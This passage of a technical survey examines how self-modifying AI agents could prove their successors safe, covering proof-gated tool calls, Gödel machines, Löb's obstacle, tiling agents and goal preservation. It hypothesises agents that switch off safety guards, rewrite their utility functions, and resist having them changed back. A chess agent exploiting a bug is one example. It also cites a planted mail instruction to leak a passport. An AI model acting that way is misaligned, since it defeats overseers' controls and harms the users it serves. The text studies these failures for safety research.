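To state what the agent must prove, let C(s) mean that state s complies with the contract. Let M(s, s′) mean that, according to a model of the tool, a call that starts in s may pass through s′. For every compliant state s that fits what the agent can see, it must prove both of the following:

- There is some s′ with M(s, s′).
- Every s′ with M(s, s′) satisfies C(s′).

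The second condition is the safety requirement, and the first prevents it from being met trivially. Without the first, if the model excluded a call, no s′ would satisfy M(s, s′), so the second condition would hold automatically and the agent could get approval for actions that nobody had modelled.

In the example session, the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The Airlock refuses because the hotel has no rating, and when the agent requests one, the rating is 5. The agent then gets a message in its mail with an instruction to send the passport to a stranger's address, and the Airlock refuses that too. These refusals work because the agent can't prove a false statement, so the Airlock doesn't need to detect the conflict of interest or the planted instruction.

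Ciliberto and colleagues prove by induction over operations that the contract holds at every moment from its start until it closes. They make four assumptions:

- The checker accepts only valid proofs.
- The models cover everything that can happen during a call.
- The contract starts in a compliant state, and the Airlock's own background steps keep it compliant.
- The Airlock runs as specified.

None of these concerns the agent, so an agent inside the Airlock could rewrite itself between calls without affecting the theorem.

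The world may also change while the agent is writing a proof, so the proof must cover every state that could arise during a stated number of the Airlock's background steps. It expires after that. The background steps let the Airlock take corrective action or close the contract when doing nothing would break it, for instance when a deadline is near.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes an agent, the Gödel machine, that also rewrites itself only after finding a proof. But it can rewrite any of its software, including the part that searches for proofs. The machine starts with two programs. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs, using axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, what its designer knows about the environment, and a utility function u, such as the expected total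 reward over the rest of the machine's life.

The searcher generates possible rewrites, and for each one it tries to prove this statement:

u(make this rewrite now) > u(keep searching)

The machine makes the rewrite as soon as it finds a proof. Schmidhuber proves that, if the axioms are consistent, every such rewrite is optimal in the sense that making it has higher utility than waiting for any alternative the searcher would find later. This holds because the utility of continuing to search already accounts for those alternatives. The utility of making the rewrite likewise accounts for everything the rewritten machine later does to itself, so a rewrite that led to bad later rewrites would not pass the test.

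Consistency of the axioms is a weak basis for a safety guarantee, because consistent axioms can still describe the hardware incorrectly. The machine could then prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

The theorem is also about utility, not about avoiding D. Suppose a rewrite is certain to gain 10 units of reward but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of entering D, which u counts as a loss of 1,000. The expected gain is 10 − 1 = 9, so the machine would prefer this rewrite to no change. To guarantee that the machine never enters D, a designer would have to demand a second proof, that the rewrite preserves I. Since I requires an intact gate, this requirement would also change how the machine treats its proof searcher. Schmidhuber notes that the machine may delete the searcher in an environment where the best policy is to repeat one simple action as fast as possible. Deleting it is harmless if the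 remaining program is safe and never changes, but if that program can still modify itself, nothing checks the modifications.

Nobody has built a full Gödel machine.

### Building from proven parts

Melo and colleagues propose building agents from components with a proven property, and they give examples of properties that still hold when components are combined. A layer of a neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so any finite stack of layers finishes its computation. If the final layer maps every number to the range from 0 to 1, the output can always serve as a probability, whatever the earlier layers do.

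Such guarantees can fail if the agent loops forever. A language model generates text until it produces an end marker, which may never happen, so operators impose a maximum length. An agent calls the model repeatedly in an outer loop, which may also never end. A judge function that checks only finished outputs would then have nothing to check. Melo and colleagues therefore require the whole agent to reach a final state within a limited number of steps, which a counter can enforce. They also suggest a utility function that subtracts a growing penalty for running time, which gives the agent a reason to stop but, unlike a counter in the trusted core, doesn't force it to.

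Melo and colleagues claim that once an agent is certain to halt, its other properties become decidable. This is true only if its inputs are limited too. For example, a program could read a number n, simulate another program for n steps, and give a forbidden output if the simulated program has halted by then. It halts for every n, yet a general method for deciding whether such programs ever give the forbidden output would solve the halting problem. If a counter limits the agent's whole lifetime and each input has a fixed size, the number of cases is finite and the claim holds. Melo and colleagues also point out that an agent certain to halt can still be unsafe.

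The ten-second limit in the scheduler's wrapper deals with the same problem. Without it, a planner that never returned a proposal would freeze the loop. The frozen scheduler would satisfy its guarantee because it would execute no unapproved actions, but it could not move a meeting out of a flooded room.

### What a proof-based gate gives up

Moser and colleagues argue that a sound gate that requires proof of safety must reject infinitely many safe changes. This would be a serious defect in a gate that inspected other people's programs, because it could not control how they were written. But an agent that designs its own successors can choose a design that it knows how to prove safe.

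If a simple check can recognise D, the agent does not have to give up any safe behaviour. Let q be a safe program whose safety nobody can prove. Another program, q′, can run q one step at a time, check before each step whether it would enter D, and stop if it would. We can easily prove that q′ is safe. Because q is safe, the check never stops it, so q′ does exactly what q would do, only more slowly.

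This works only if the check can determine from the current state and the next step whether that step would enter D. It can detect that an unapproved action is about to run, but not that the guard has no effect on any input, because that depends on all the runs that might follow.

Keeping the agent useful is harder. A Gödel machine must ignore any change that it cannot prove is an improvement, including improvements whose proofs are too long for its remaining time and memory. People often adopt improvements based on evidence, and engineers usually choose between trained networks by testing them, not by proving that one is better. So Schmidhuber seems too quick to dismiss this limitation because he thinks humans can't do much without a proof either.

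A gate can require a proof that a new planner is safe but only a week's trial as evidence that it books more meetings. With the fixed wrapper, one safety proof covers every planner, so the agent only has to test how useful each one is.

### What the proof leaves uncovered

A proof applies to a mathematical description of the agent, and the real agent may differ from it. Even an accurate description may specify the wrong state to exclude. For example, the scheduler's guard blocks the deletion of other people's appointments, but a planner searching for free slots might instead move them to the year 2090. If the guard allowed this, the theorem about the scheduler would still be true, but the appointments would be effectively deleted.

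Ciliberto and colleagues accept that enforcing a contract cannot correct wrong terms. Some terms also depend on judgement, such as whether a hotel is good. No formula captures this, so the parties to the travel contract appoint a language model with a fixed prompt as an expert and treat its recorded ratings as true. If flattering photographs lead the model to overrate a bad hotel, the agent can book that hotel and still have a valid proof that it kept the contract.

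Assumptions about the environment can be false as well. Suppose the model of a booking tool allows a price to rise by at most 5 euros a minute, but the real price jumps by 50. A contract could then be broken even though the proof is valid. One theorem about L3M states that a file tool can't name a path leading out of the agent's folders. The theorem covers only the text of the path. On a real disk, a link inside a folder can point somewhere else, so a separate check has to inspect links when the tool runs.

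When a theorem depends on such an assumption about the world, Eisenach and colleagues state it in the theorem, along with the observations that would show it to be false. One such assumption is that Git, the program that stores the agents' files, returns the same data it saved. These assumptions could still be false, but engineers can monitor for the observations that would show this.

Faulty hardware can break any of these guarantees, because an error could make the gate accept an invalid proof. Schmidhuber suggests that a realistic Gödel machine should treat its theorems as true only with some probability.

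The dangerous state may be impossible to define for a learned network. In the scheduler, a few lines of code determine whether the guard is skipped. But if the danger is that a network has started planning how to get round its guard, nobody can write down which values of its possibly billions of internal numbers count as that state, so the designer has no condition I with which to begin the induction. A wrapper avoids this difficulty because its proof concerns only what the network can affect.

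Even a precise property can be hard to check in a trained network, which has far too many inputs to try one at a time. Melo and colleagues suggest examining regions of inputs instead. In a common type of network, each unit is either on or off, and the network is a linear function within any region where no unit switches. But a single layer of 300 units can divide the inputs into as many as 2^300 regions, about 2 × 10^90, so listing them all is feasible only for small networks or ones with few regions.

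### The case for provably safe AI

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that building AI to satisfy proven requirements is the only path to general AI that people can control. They expected AI to do much of the proving. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, sets out a general framework with three parts: a world model, which describes how the AI affects the world; a specification of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which supplies a proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

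Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. In his view, the threats that worry people most involve systems that nobody can model precisely enough for a proof, and whose starting conditions nobody can measure precisely enough either. This is a strong objection to any promise that an AI will never harm people. It matters less for a promise about the agent's own program, because the world model then has to cover only the hardware, the isolation and the tools, not human biology or society.

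*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues more generally, from the theorems of Gödel and Turing, that any AI expressive enough to be general will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways. This may well be true of the planner in the scheduler's wrapper. But we can prove that the scheduler will execute only what the guard approves without predicting what the planner will propose.

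Another objection is that proofs take too much work. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues verified seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof took about 200,000 lines. An agent that rewrote itself every day could not wait for people to write proofs that long.

Language models have begun to take over this work. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a 2026 project in which one helped develop a substantial proof of correctness for a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a machine can run. The proofs in their own travel example are much easier. Each fits on a single line because it covers one tool call and the contract's conditions are simple, such as a total that must not exceed 2,000 euros.

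The proofs in both the Airlock and L3M concern the software around the agent's language model, not the model itself, so a larger model does not make them any harder. Eisenach and colleagues assume that an attacker may control the model's choices, and they try to limit what the model could then do.

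## Why an agent has trouble trusting its successors' proofs

An agent that wants to replace its proof-checking gate, or build a successor that writes its own proofs, has to approve another reasoner, including conclusions that reasoner has not yet reached.

### Approving actions that the agent cannot foresee

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in a simple model. Yudkowsky's announcement of their paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, describes "tiling" agents, which approve building very similar agents with similar goals, so the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

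The agent in the model, like the one Fallenstein imagines, acts only on what it has proved. To adapt this rule to the dangerous state D, let Safe(b) mean that action b does not lead to D, and let T be the agent's proof system. T could be ZFC, the axioms of set theory from which mathematicians can derive almost all ordinary mathematics. The agent takes action b only if it has found a proof of Safe(b) in T. Building a successor that follows the same rule is also an action, so the agent must first prove that building it is safe.

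A scheduler that could already work out every decision its successor would make next year could check each one in turn, but it would have little reason to build the successor. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) takes from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff the Vingean Principle, which requires that a parent be able to trust a successor by reasoning about its properties in the abstract, without predicting its actions. This kind of reasoning is called *Vingean reflection*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who observed that a writer can't foresee exactly what a character much cleverer than the writer would do.

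An agent might argue that its successor will be safe because the successor will act only on proofs, and whatever has a proof is true. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, test this argument on an agent with two parts. An untrusted suggester proposes an action, together with a proof that it is at least as good as a default such as doing nothing. A verifier checks the proof and falls back on the default if the proof is invalid. An outside observer can see that the agent will do at least as well as the default, provided that T, the theory used for the proofs, proves only true statements. The agent can use the same argument about its successor only if it can prove that T proves only true statements.

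### Löb's theorem

Write □A for the statement "T proves A", expressed in the language of T itself. The statement □A → A then means that if T proves A, A is true. We might expect T to prove this for every A. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it does so only in the cases where it is no use:

If T proves □A → A, then T proves A.

In words, a system can prove that its own proof of A would be reliable only if it can already prove A. The theorem holds for any system that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. It follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency:

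1. Suppose T proves □A → A. Let T′ be T with the extra axiom "A is false".
2. T′ proves that A is false and also proves □A → A, so it proves that T does not prove A.
3. If T does not prove A, then adding "A is false" to T causes no contradiction. T′ can follow this reasoning, so T′ proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, T′ is therefore inconsistent. This means that "A is false" contradicts T, so T proves A.

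### The obstacle, line by line

The parent now tries to approve a successor that uses the same system T.

1. By reading the successor's code, the parent proves that if the successor takes action b, then □Safe(b).
2. To approve the successor, the parent has to prove that if the successor takes action b, then Safe(b).
3. To get from line 1 to line 2, it needs □Safe(b) → Safe(b).
4. It cannot foresee which actions the successor will take, so it needs this for every possible b.
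5. By Löb's theorem, T proves □Safe(b) → Safe(b) only if T proves Safe(b).
6. T would therefore have to prove that every possible action is safe, including the one that disables the guard. If T proves only true statements, it does not prove this, and the parent cannot approve the successor.

This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, prevents the parent from approving even an exact copy of itself by this argument. Its designers also cannot solve it by adding line 3 to T as an axiom for all statements. If A is "0 = 1", the axiom amounts to the claim that T is consistent, and a system that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including that disabling the guard is safe.

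The problem also affects agents that modify nothing. *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it in the machine's own formal system. The assistant reports that it has proved A, which would permit some action. The machine knows exactly how the assistant reasons, but it can conclude only that A is provable, not that A is true. To act on A, it has to fetch the proof and check every line, although it already knows the check will succeed. If the proof is too long to check, the machine can never act on A.

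Weaver shows that an obvious repair, letting the machine act on "A is provable" wherever it may act on A, doesn't cover every case. The machine might prove "A is true or A is provable" without being able to prove either half. It then still isn't allowed to act, even though proving either half would allow the same action.

An agent that trusts all proofs up to a length limit, but none longer, still faces the obstacle if the limit is generous. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Let A[k] be a statement about a number k. Suppose that, for all k above some threshold, a system proves "if A[k] has a proof of length at most k, then A[k] is true". Then, for all k above some possibly larger threshold, the system has a proof of A[k] of length at most k.

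### What the obstacle does not show

The Löbian obstacle is distinct from undecidability, and *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) lists it separately from Rice's theorem. It arises even when there is only one program to judge and that program is so simple that an engineer who trusts T could prove it safe in a few lines.

An agent that can't approve a successor keeps its present code, so the obstacle prevents it from improving but doesn't make it dangerous.

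The difficulty disappears if the successor's safety depends on a check that the parent can verify directly. Suppose a fixed filter, like the guard in the scheduler's wrapper, accepts only bookings of listed rooms. The parent can prove from the filter's code that every booking the filter accepts is safe, regardless of what the successor believes or proves.

If the filter instead accepts any action that comes with a proof of Safe(b) in T, then "whatever the filter accepts is safe" becomes □Safe(b) → Safe(b), and the obstacle returns. This matters only if the agent itself has to prove that implication. When the filter belongs to the trusted core, its designers can vouch for T from outside T, and the induction over rewrites works as before.

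How much this obstacle matters depends on whether an agent can keep its core unchanged forever. If a fixed layer can supervise a planner of any ability, designers can avoid the problem. Fallenstein and Soares doubt that a self-improving agent will always keep such an arrangement. For instance, it might spread itself over many computers until no single program fills the original agent's role. It would then be unclear where the fixed layer should be, and the agent itself would have to justify the new design.

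Moser and colleagues describe research in this area as a search for conditions that let an agent reason about its successors without becoming inconsistent or too conservative. All the proposals involve some tradeoff.

### A chain of weaker systems

Löb's theorem limits what a system can prove about itself, but a system can vouch for a weaker one. Start with T0 = ZFC. Let T1 be T0 with the added axioms that whatever T0 proves is true, let T2 add the same trust in T1, and let T3 add trust in T2. An agent that starts with T3 can then approve three generations:

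- The first agent uses T3, which contains the axiom that T2's theorems are true. It can approve a successor that uses T2.
- That successor can approve one that uses T1.
- The T1 agent can approve one that uses T0.
- The T0 agent has no axiom that vouches for any proof system, so it cannot approve a further successor in this way.

Fallenstein and Soares give the example of an agent that starts with T7 and can rewrite itself seven times. The systems are all consistent if there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, a very large kind of infinite set whose existence is a standard extra assumption in set theory.

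They do not find this solution satisfactory, but the chain can be as long as a designer likes. The rule for adding axioms is the same at every level, so a system with a trillion levels is short to write down, and at one rewrite a second it would last more than 31,000 years. I think a long chain is a better solution than it looks for an agent with a limited task, but it has drawbacks. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, leaving the code unchanged is also a choice of successor, so ordinary steps can use up levels too. No successor can have more levels than its parent, and two agents cannot approve each other. When the levels run out, someone outside has to restore them.

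### The button that nobody presses

It may seem that a cleverer logic could simply give the agent full trust in its future self. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent that shows why this would be a mistake. The agent wants a button to be pressed at some time, but it doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button, or do nothing and face the same choice again. It reasons as follows:

1. Suppose I do not press the button now.
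2. At the next step, either I will press it, or I will have found a valid argument that it will still get pressed later.
3. Either way, the button will get pressed.
4. So I need not press it now.

The situation at the next step is the same, so the agent repeats its reasoning and never presses the button. This is the *procrastination paradox*. The informal argument doesn't depend on the details of formal logic, only on the agent trusting its later reasoning enough. An agent that uses plain ZFC can't justify step 3, so it presses the button immediately. Fallenstein and Soares therefore see the Löbian obstacle as what solves the paradox in ZFC, and they warn that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

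If the agent breaks a promise never to enter D, it does so at a particular step, and the version acting at that step cannot rely on a later version to keep the promise. The button goal never fails at a particular step, because the agent might still press the button later. Computer scientists call the first kind of requirement a *safety property* and the second a *liveness property*. A duty to repair a damaged guard "eventually" is a liveness property, so the agent can keep putting the repair off. Adding a one-hour deadline makes the duty a safety property.

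### Trust that does not run out

Fallenstein and Soares report a result that fits safety properties well. Fallenstein constructed an infinite sequence of systems T0, T1, T2 and so on, all of which prove only true statements and each of which trusts the next. An agent can therefore keep rewriting itself indefinitely, moving to the next system each time. The trust covers only statements of the form "for every number m, ψ(m)", where a computer can check ψ(m) for any given m. If the agent's environment is computable, "the agent does not enter D in its first m steps" is a suitable ψ(m).

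The drawback is that the agent can't rely on a successor's proof of anything else, such as a proof that the button will some day get pressed. Fallenstein and Soares show that the method also works for an agent that maximises total reward, if it discounts later rewards enough for the sum of the discount factors to be finite. Whatever happens after a late enough step then makes almost no difference to the total.

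Yudkowsky and Herreshoff proposed another method, *parametric polymorphism*, in which every generation can use the same system. The system contains a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number. Under its extra axioms, if κ is greater than 0 and the system proves A, then A is true with κ − 1 in place of κ.

For the scheduler, one could set this up as follows. At every step, an agent acts only if it can prove that the scheduler will not be in D at this step or at any of the next κ steps. If it finds no suitable action, it stops for good, which is also safe. A parent that wants to install a successor with the same rule considers two cases:

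- If κ = 0, only the present step counts, and the parent can check the installation directly.
- If κ is greater than 0, the parent again checks the present step. At the next step, the successor will act only on a proof that covers that step and the κ steps after it. The parent may rely on this proof with κ − 1 in place of κ, so it covers the next step and the κ − 1 steps after it. Together with the present step, this is exactly the period that the parent's own rule requires.

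The parent can therefore approve the successor, which can approve its own successor by the same argument. An outsider can confirm by induction on κ that the system is reliable. When κ = 0, the extra axioms are trivially true. If all the theorems are true for one value of κ, then the axioms, and therefore the theorems, are true for the next value. The scheduler therefore never enters D.

The agent cannot draw that last conclusion. It proves that D is at least κ steps away, but it can't generalise from κ to all numbers, because its axioms treat κ as one particular number. It still makes the right decisions, but it can't give the full guarantee itself. The method also doesn't suit goals without a deadline. In a 2014 technical report, Fallenstein showed that in one formalisation of parametric polymorphism the mathematical strength still decreases.

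### Weaver's systems that affirm their own soundness

Weaver changes what the agent has to establish before it acts. He adds the predicate "is assertible" to the agent's system, which roughly means that a statement has a perfect rational justification. If A is true, the system may infer that A is assertible, but it has no general rule for the reverse inference. Such a rule would treat every justification as sound, including ones that depended on the rule itself. The logic also does not apply the law of excluded middle (every statement is either true or false) to statements about assertibility.

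These restrictions prevent the usual paradoxes. For example, a sentence L might mean "L is not assertible". If L were true, L would be assertible, which contradicts what L means. The system can therefore prove that L is false, but it lacks the rule needed to derive a contradiction from this.

Weaver proves that such a system can show that all of its own theorems are assertible. He then adds a rule that whenever A permits the agent to take an action, "A is assertible" permits it too. The agent can now act on its assistant's report, because whatever the assistant has proved is assertible. It can also act on "A is true or A is provable", because A is assertible in both cases.

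The agent still never proves that its own theorems are true, so part of the guarantee has to come from outside the system. Weaver provides that part by proving that if the underlying axioms of arithmetic are true, the system never proves a false statement of arithmetic and never proves that a false one is assertible.

Delegating actions is harder, as Weaver acknowledges, because the parent has to endorse all of the successor's future judgements at once. If the successor may act when safety is assertible, the parent can conclude only that it is assertible that safety is assertible, so each handover adds a layer of assertibility. With a fixed limit on the number of layers, the line of successors would eventually have to end, as in the chain of weaker systems.

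To avoid this, Weaver gives the agents limits κ1, κ2, κ3 and so on, each exactly one more than the next. These cannot all be ordinary whole numbers, which cannot decrease for ever, but they cause no contradiction because any proof uses only finitely many of them. All the agents can then reason in the same system, and each can approve the next. Weaver suggests thinking of κ1 as some unspecified very large number. He admits that the construction is nonstandard, but suspects that any solution to the problem as posed will be. He also assumes without proof that his earlier results carry over to the system with these extra numbers.

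He mentions the much simpler alternative of letting the successor prove theorems but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. That is close to a trusted core, and it seems the better choice for a guarantee about the agent's own program.

### Probabilities instead of proofs

Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent that claims to be only 99% sure of its successor might therefore escape the obstacle.

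Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz proposed a system of this kind in the same year. Let P(A) be the probability that the agent gives to A, where A may itself be about P. Their *reflection principle* requires that, for all rational numbers a and b:

If a < P(A) < b, then the agent gives probability 1 to the statement "a < P(A) < b".

A coherent assignment of probabilities can provably satisfy this principle for all statements at once. The agent trusts its knowledge of its own current probabilities, to any finite precision. The principle does not imply that statements with high probability are true.

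The qualifier "to any finite precision" is necessary. Let L be the statement "P(L) is less than 1". If P(L) were less than 1, the agent would be certain of that fact, which is L itself, so P(L) would be 1, a contradiction. Therefore P(L) = 1, which means the agent is certain of a false statement, that P(L) is less than 1. But it is also certain that P(L) is greater than 0.999, and likewise for every other fraction below 1, so its error is smaller than any positive number.

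This small concession avoids the contradiction, but Demski and colleagues note that the system is not computationally feasible. Fallenstein also found that it is subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as systems based on proof.

### Logical induction

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues describe a computable method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The method revises these probabilities each day as it computes for longer. The main requirement is that no efficiently computable betting strategy can win unlimited amounts against the probabilities while risking only a limited amount.

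One consequence is a *self-trust* theorem. Let A1, A2, A3, ... be a sequence of statements that a program can generate efficiently, such as "rewrite n is safe". Let p be a threshold, such as 0.99, and let f(n) be some day after day n. Roughly, the theorem is that on day n the agent's probability for An, given that it will give An a probability above p on day f(n), is at least p minus an amount that approaches zero as n grows.

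The exact version replaces the sharp condition "above p" with a weight w. This is 0 if the later probability is at most p, and it rises to 1 as the later probability climbs slightly above p. Let E stand for the agent's expected value on day n, and count An as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The theorem then states that

E(An × w) ≥ p × E(w) − ε(n),

where ε(n) approaches zero.

So the agent trusts the probabilities that the same procedure will assign after running for longer. The theorem does not cover a redesigned successor, because that is a different procedure.

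A more serious weakness is that the theorem holds only in the limit. For any tolerance, there is a day after which the shortfall stays below it, but the theorem does not give that day. The shortfall could be large for the first million rewrites without contradicting the theorem, and a single bad rewrite is enough for the scheduler to lose its guard. Demski and colleagues warn that the early beliefs of a logical inductor, an agent that uses this method, can be almost anything. Even with no shortfall, a 99% chance that a rewrite is safe does not guarantee that the scheduler will never enter D.

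### Reflection inside proof assistants

A few researchers have tried to implement proof-based trust in proof-checking software. In 2015, Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented a reflection principle in HOL4, a proof assistant for higher-order logic. The principle lets a user infer a statement from the fact that it has a proof. To justify this, they assumed that a large cardinal exists and used it to build a model of the logic inside the logic. With an infinite hierarchy of such assumptions, they extended the method to what they called model polymorphism, which is meant for verifying systems that can replace themselves.

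This does not contradict Löb's theorem, because the extra assumption justifies trusting only proofs that don't use it. The result is a working, machine-checked version of one link in a chain of weaker systems, and it likewise requires an extra assumption.

Other projects have checked theory related to the obstacle. Jason Gross, Jack Gallagher and Fallenstein proved a version of Löb's theorem in the language Agda in 2016. *Math for AI safety* (2026) reports that Duclaux and colleagues have machine-checked Löbian cooperation, in which two programs that can read each other's code use Löb's theorem to prove that they will cooperate. The theorem helps those programs because proving that they will cooperate makes them cooperate, whereas an agent judging a successor's safety needs a belief that is already true.

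### Tiling agents in 2025 and 2026

Demski and colleagues define trust in terms of preference rather than proof. An agent trusts its later self if, given the opportunity, it would not prefer to modify that later self. They study agents that follow updateless decision theory. Such an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would face.

If such an agent chooses its responses to all possible situations at once, the result follows almost immediately. When utility depends only on outward behaviour, a policy that includes a self-modification can do no better than one that behaves the same way without it. But Demski and colleagues do not consider the result satisfying, because this agent makes a single decision in advance and never has to rely on later reasoning.

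Their main theorem is about an agent that chooses each response separately. Such agents can fail to coordinate with themselves. Suppose an agent must choose between a red and a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased, and gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and otherwise nothing. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will choose red. An agent in this position could gain by modifying itself, so the theorem has to exclude such cases. It states that the agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action, given these assumptions:

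- Each self-modification changes the response to exactly one situation and cannot force further self-modifications.
- Forcing a response by self-modification has the same expected utility as giving that response anyway.
- The agent's separate choices do not conflict with each other.
- The agent knows what procedure it will use to decide.
- The agent values its future choice at least as highly as if it already knew which choice it would make.

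Demski and colleagues call the limits on self-modification "obviously severe". They compare the assumption about future choices to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They concede that this assumption almost violates the Vingean Principle.

The theorem also falls short of a guarantee about D in two ways that better assumptions would not fix. An agent that does not strictly prefer to remove its guard may still be indifferent to removing it. And the theorem protects the agent's decision procedure even if that procedure gives the guard no weight.

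*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an online paper that has not been peer reviewed, tries to relax the unrealistic demands on the agent's self-knowledge. It argues that an error in valuing future choices can inflate the apparent benefit of a self-modification by at most the size of the error. It also claims that the average error approaches zero for an agent that learns, under further assumptions about how the agent's choices interact.

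An agent's average error can approach zero even if it never stops making serious errors, as long as they become rare. Suppose the agent makes an error of size 1 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and no errors in between. After 1,048,576 steps it has made 21 errors, an average of about 0.00002 per step. But it will keep making errors of size 1, and any one of them could lead it to remove the guard.

The recent *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* replaces exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited number of steps. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski mentions a limited tiling result, which he hopes to improve significantly, for a decision theory based on logical induction. According to *Abram Demski*, his mentor page at the AI safety training programme MATS, he has since made perfecting decision theory a lower priority so that he can model something closer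 to what happens in leading AI laboratories. He now represents human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and progress in AI as another, and studies when one should trust the other.

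## Whether the agent's own goals would keep it out

An agent that can prove little about its successors might still avoid the dangerous state D simply because it doesn't want to be there. If D is bad according to its goals, and it uses those goals to choose its changes, it should reject any change that it expects to lead to D.

Steve Omohundro gave an influential version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), predicting that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification. Researchers call this tendency *goal preservation*. A successor with different goals would pursue them for the rest of its existence, so building one would usually be a bad choice by the agent's present goals.

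Omohundro lists three exceptions in a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). An agent's utility function might refer to its own stored copy, for instance by rewarding the agent for storing a zero there. The agent might benefit from adding a desire for revenge and showing it to opponents to deter them. Or the utility function might take up so much memory that the agent deletes the parts it never expects to use. Omohundro thinks this last case is unlikely, but it would matter here, because an agent confident of never coming near D could delete the clause that makes D bad.

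### Three ways to value a rewrite

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* states Omohundro's argument mathematically. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and its utility function for the next step. Each step brings a utility between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ makes later steps count for less. With γ = 0.9, the second step counts 0.9 times as much as the first, the third 0.81 times, and so on, so the highest possible total is 1/(1 − γ) = 10.

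To value a rewrite, the agent needs a utility function to judge the future by and a prediction of how it will act after the rewrite. Everitt and colleagues define three combinations:

- A *hedonistic* agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have by then.
- An *ignorant* agent judges the future by its present utility function, but predicts that it will go on acting as it would now, whatever it rewrites.
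- A *realistic* agent judges the future by its present utility function and predicts what the rewritten agent would really do.

Suppose the scheduler's utility for a day is the share of requests it meets, or 0 if the guard has no effect. With the guard working, it meets 80% of requests, so its utility is 0.8 a day. On the first day, it can keep this utility function or replace it with one that always returns 1. Under the new function, every way of running the calendar has the same utility, so suppose that if the scheduler replaces its function, it switches the guard off from the second day on to save computing time.

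| Agent | Value of keeping | Value of rewriting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 1 × 10 = 10 | Rewrite |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 | Either |
| Realistic | 8 | 0.8 (the first day only) | Keep |

The hedonistic agent would make the same choice even if it predicted the loss of the guard, because it would judge the days without a guard by the new function, which gives them the maximum score.

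Everitt and colleagues describe a chess-playing agent that can exploit a bug in its text interface to submit a command setting its utility to 1 forever. It then only needs to stop anyone from changing its utility function back. They warn that, in the worst case, such an agent would care only about surviving and might be hard to stop.

### What the refusal depends on

The paper's main theorem generalises the last row of the table. If an agent starts with the best policy by the realistic valuation, every policy it later adopts picks actions exactly as good, by the original utility function, as the first policy would have picked. The proof is by induction. The agent gives every possible observation a nonzero probability, so if a new policy would act worse after any of them, installing it has lower expected utility than keeping the old one. An agent that always takes the best action therefore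 doesn't install it.

The theorem applies only to an agent that foresees the effects of its changes, judges them by its present goals, optimises perfectly and knows which of its actions modify it. A modification must not add or subtract utility in itself, or affect what the agent observes.

Even then, the theorem covers only situations that the agent's own choices lead to. If a hardware fault makes the scheduler take an action it would never choose, a later policy may behave terribly, and the theorem does not rule this out.

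Discounting is another reason why good choices don't guarantee that the agent will stay out of D. At γ = 0.9, all rewards after day 50 have a combined value of at most 0.9^50 × 10, or about 0.05. Suppose an action would let the scheduler meet 90% of requests today instead of 80%, but would permanently break the guard on day 51. The scheduler would gain 0.1 and lose about 0.04, so a perfectly rational, realistic scheduler would take the action even if it puts a very low value on losing its guard.

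### Agents that are almost rational

No real agent always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, study what happens to the theorem without that assumption. They call an agent an *ε-optimizer* if its choices cost it at most ε of expected total utility compared with the best available. For an agent that meets this standard when it starts, they prove that the expected loss at step t, compared with going back to the original policy at that point, can be as large as

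min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ)),

and they construct an agent that comes within a factor of γ of this bound.

The first term comes from discounting. A loss of δ that begins at step t counts as only γ^(t−1) × δ when measured from the first step. The agent's errors may total as much as ε, so δ can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1). The second term is the most the agent could have earned, so it can't lose more than that.

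With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and an error of ε = 0.01, a thousandth of the highest possible total of 10, the possible loss grows tenfold about every 22 days and reaches the full 10 on day 67. In the construction of Tětek and colleagues, each version of the agent installs the next, and with these numbers the versions do the right thing through day 66 and the wrong thing every day after that. Discounted to day 1, the loss is 0.9^66 × 10, or just under 0.01, which is within the tolerance. Lighter discounting delays the collapse, which can come on day 689 if γ = 0.99 and the error is again a thousandth of the maximum.

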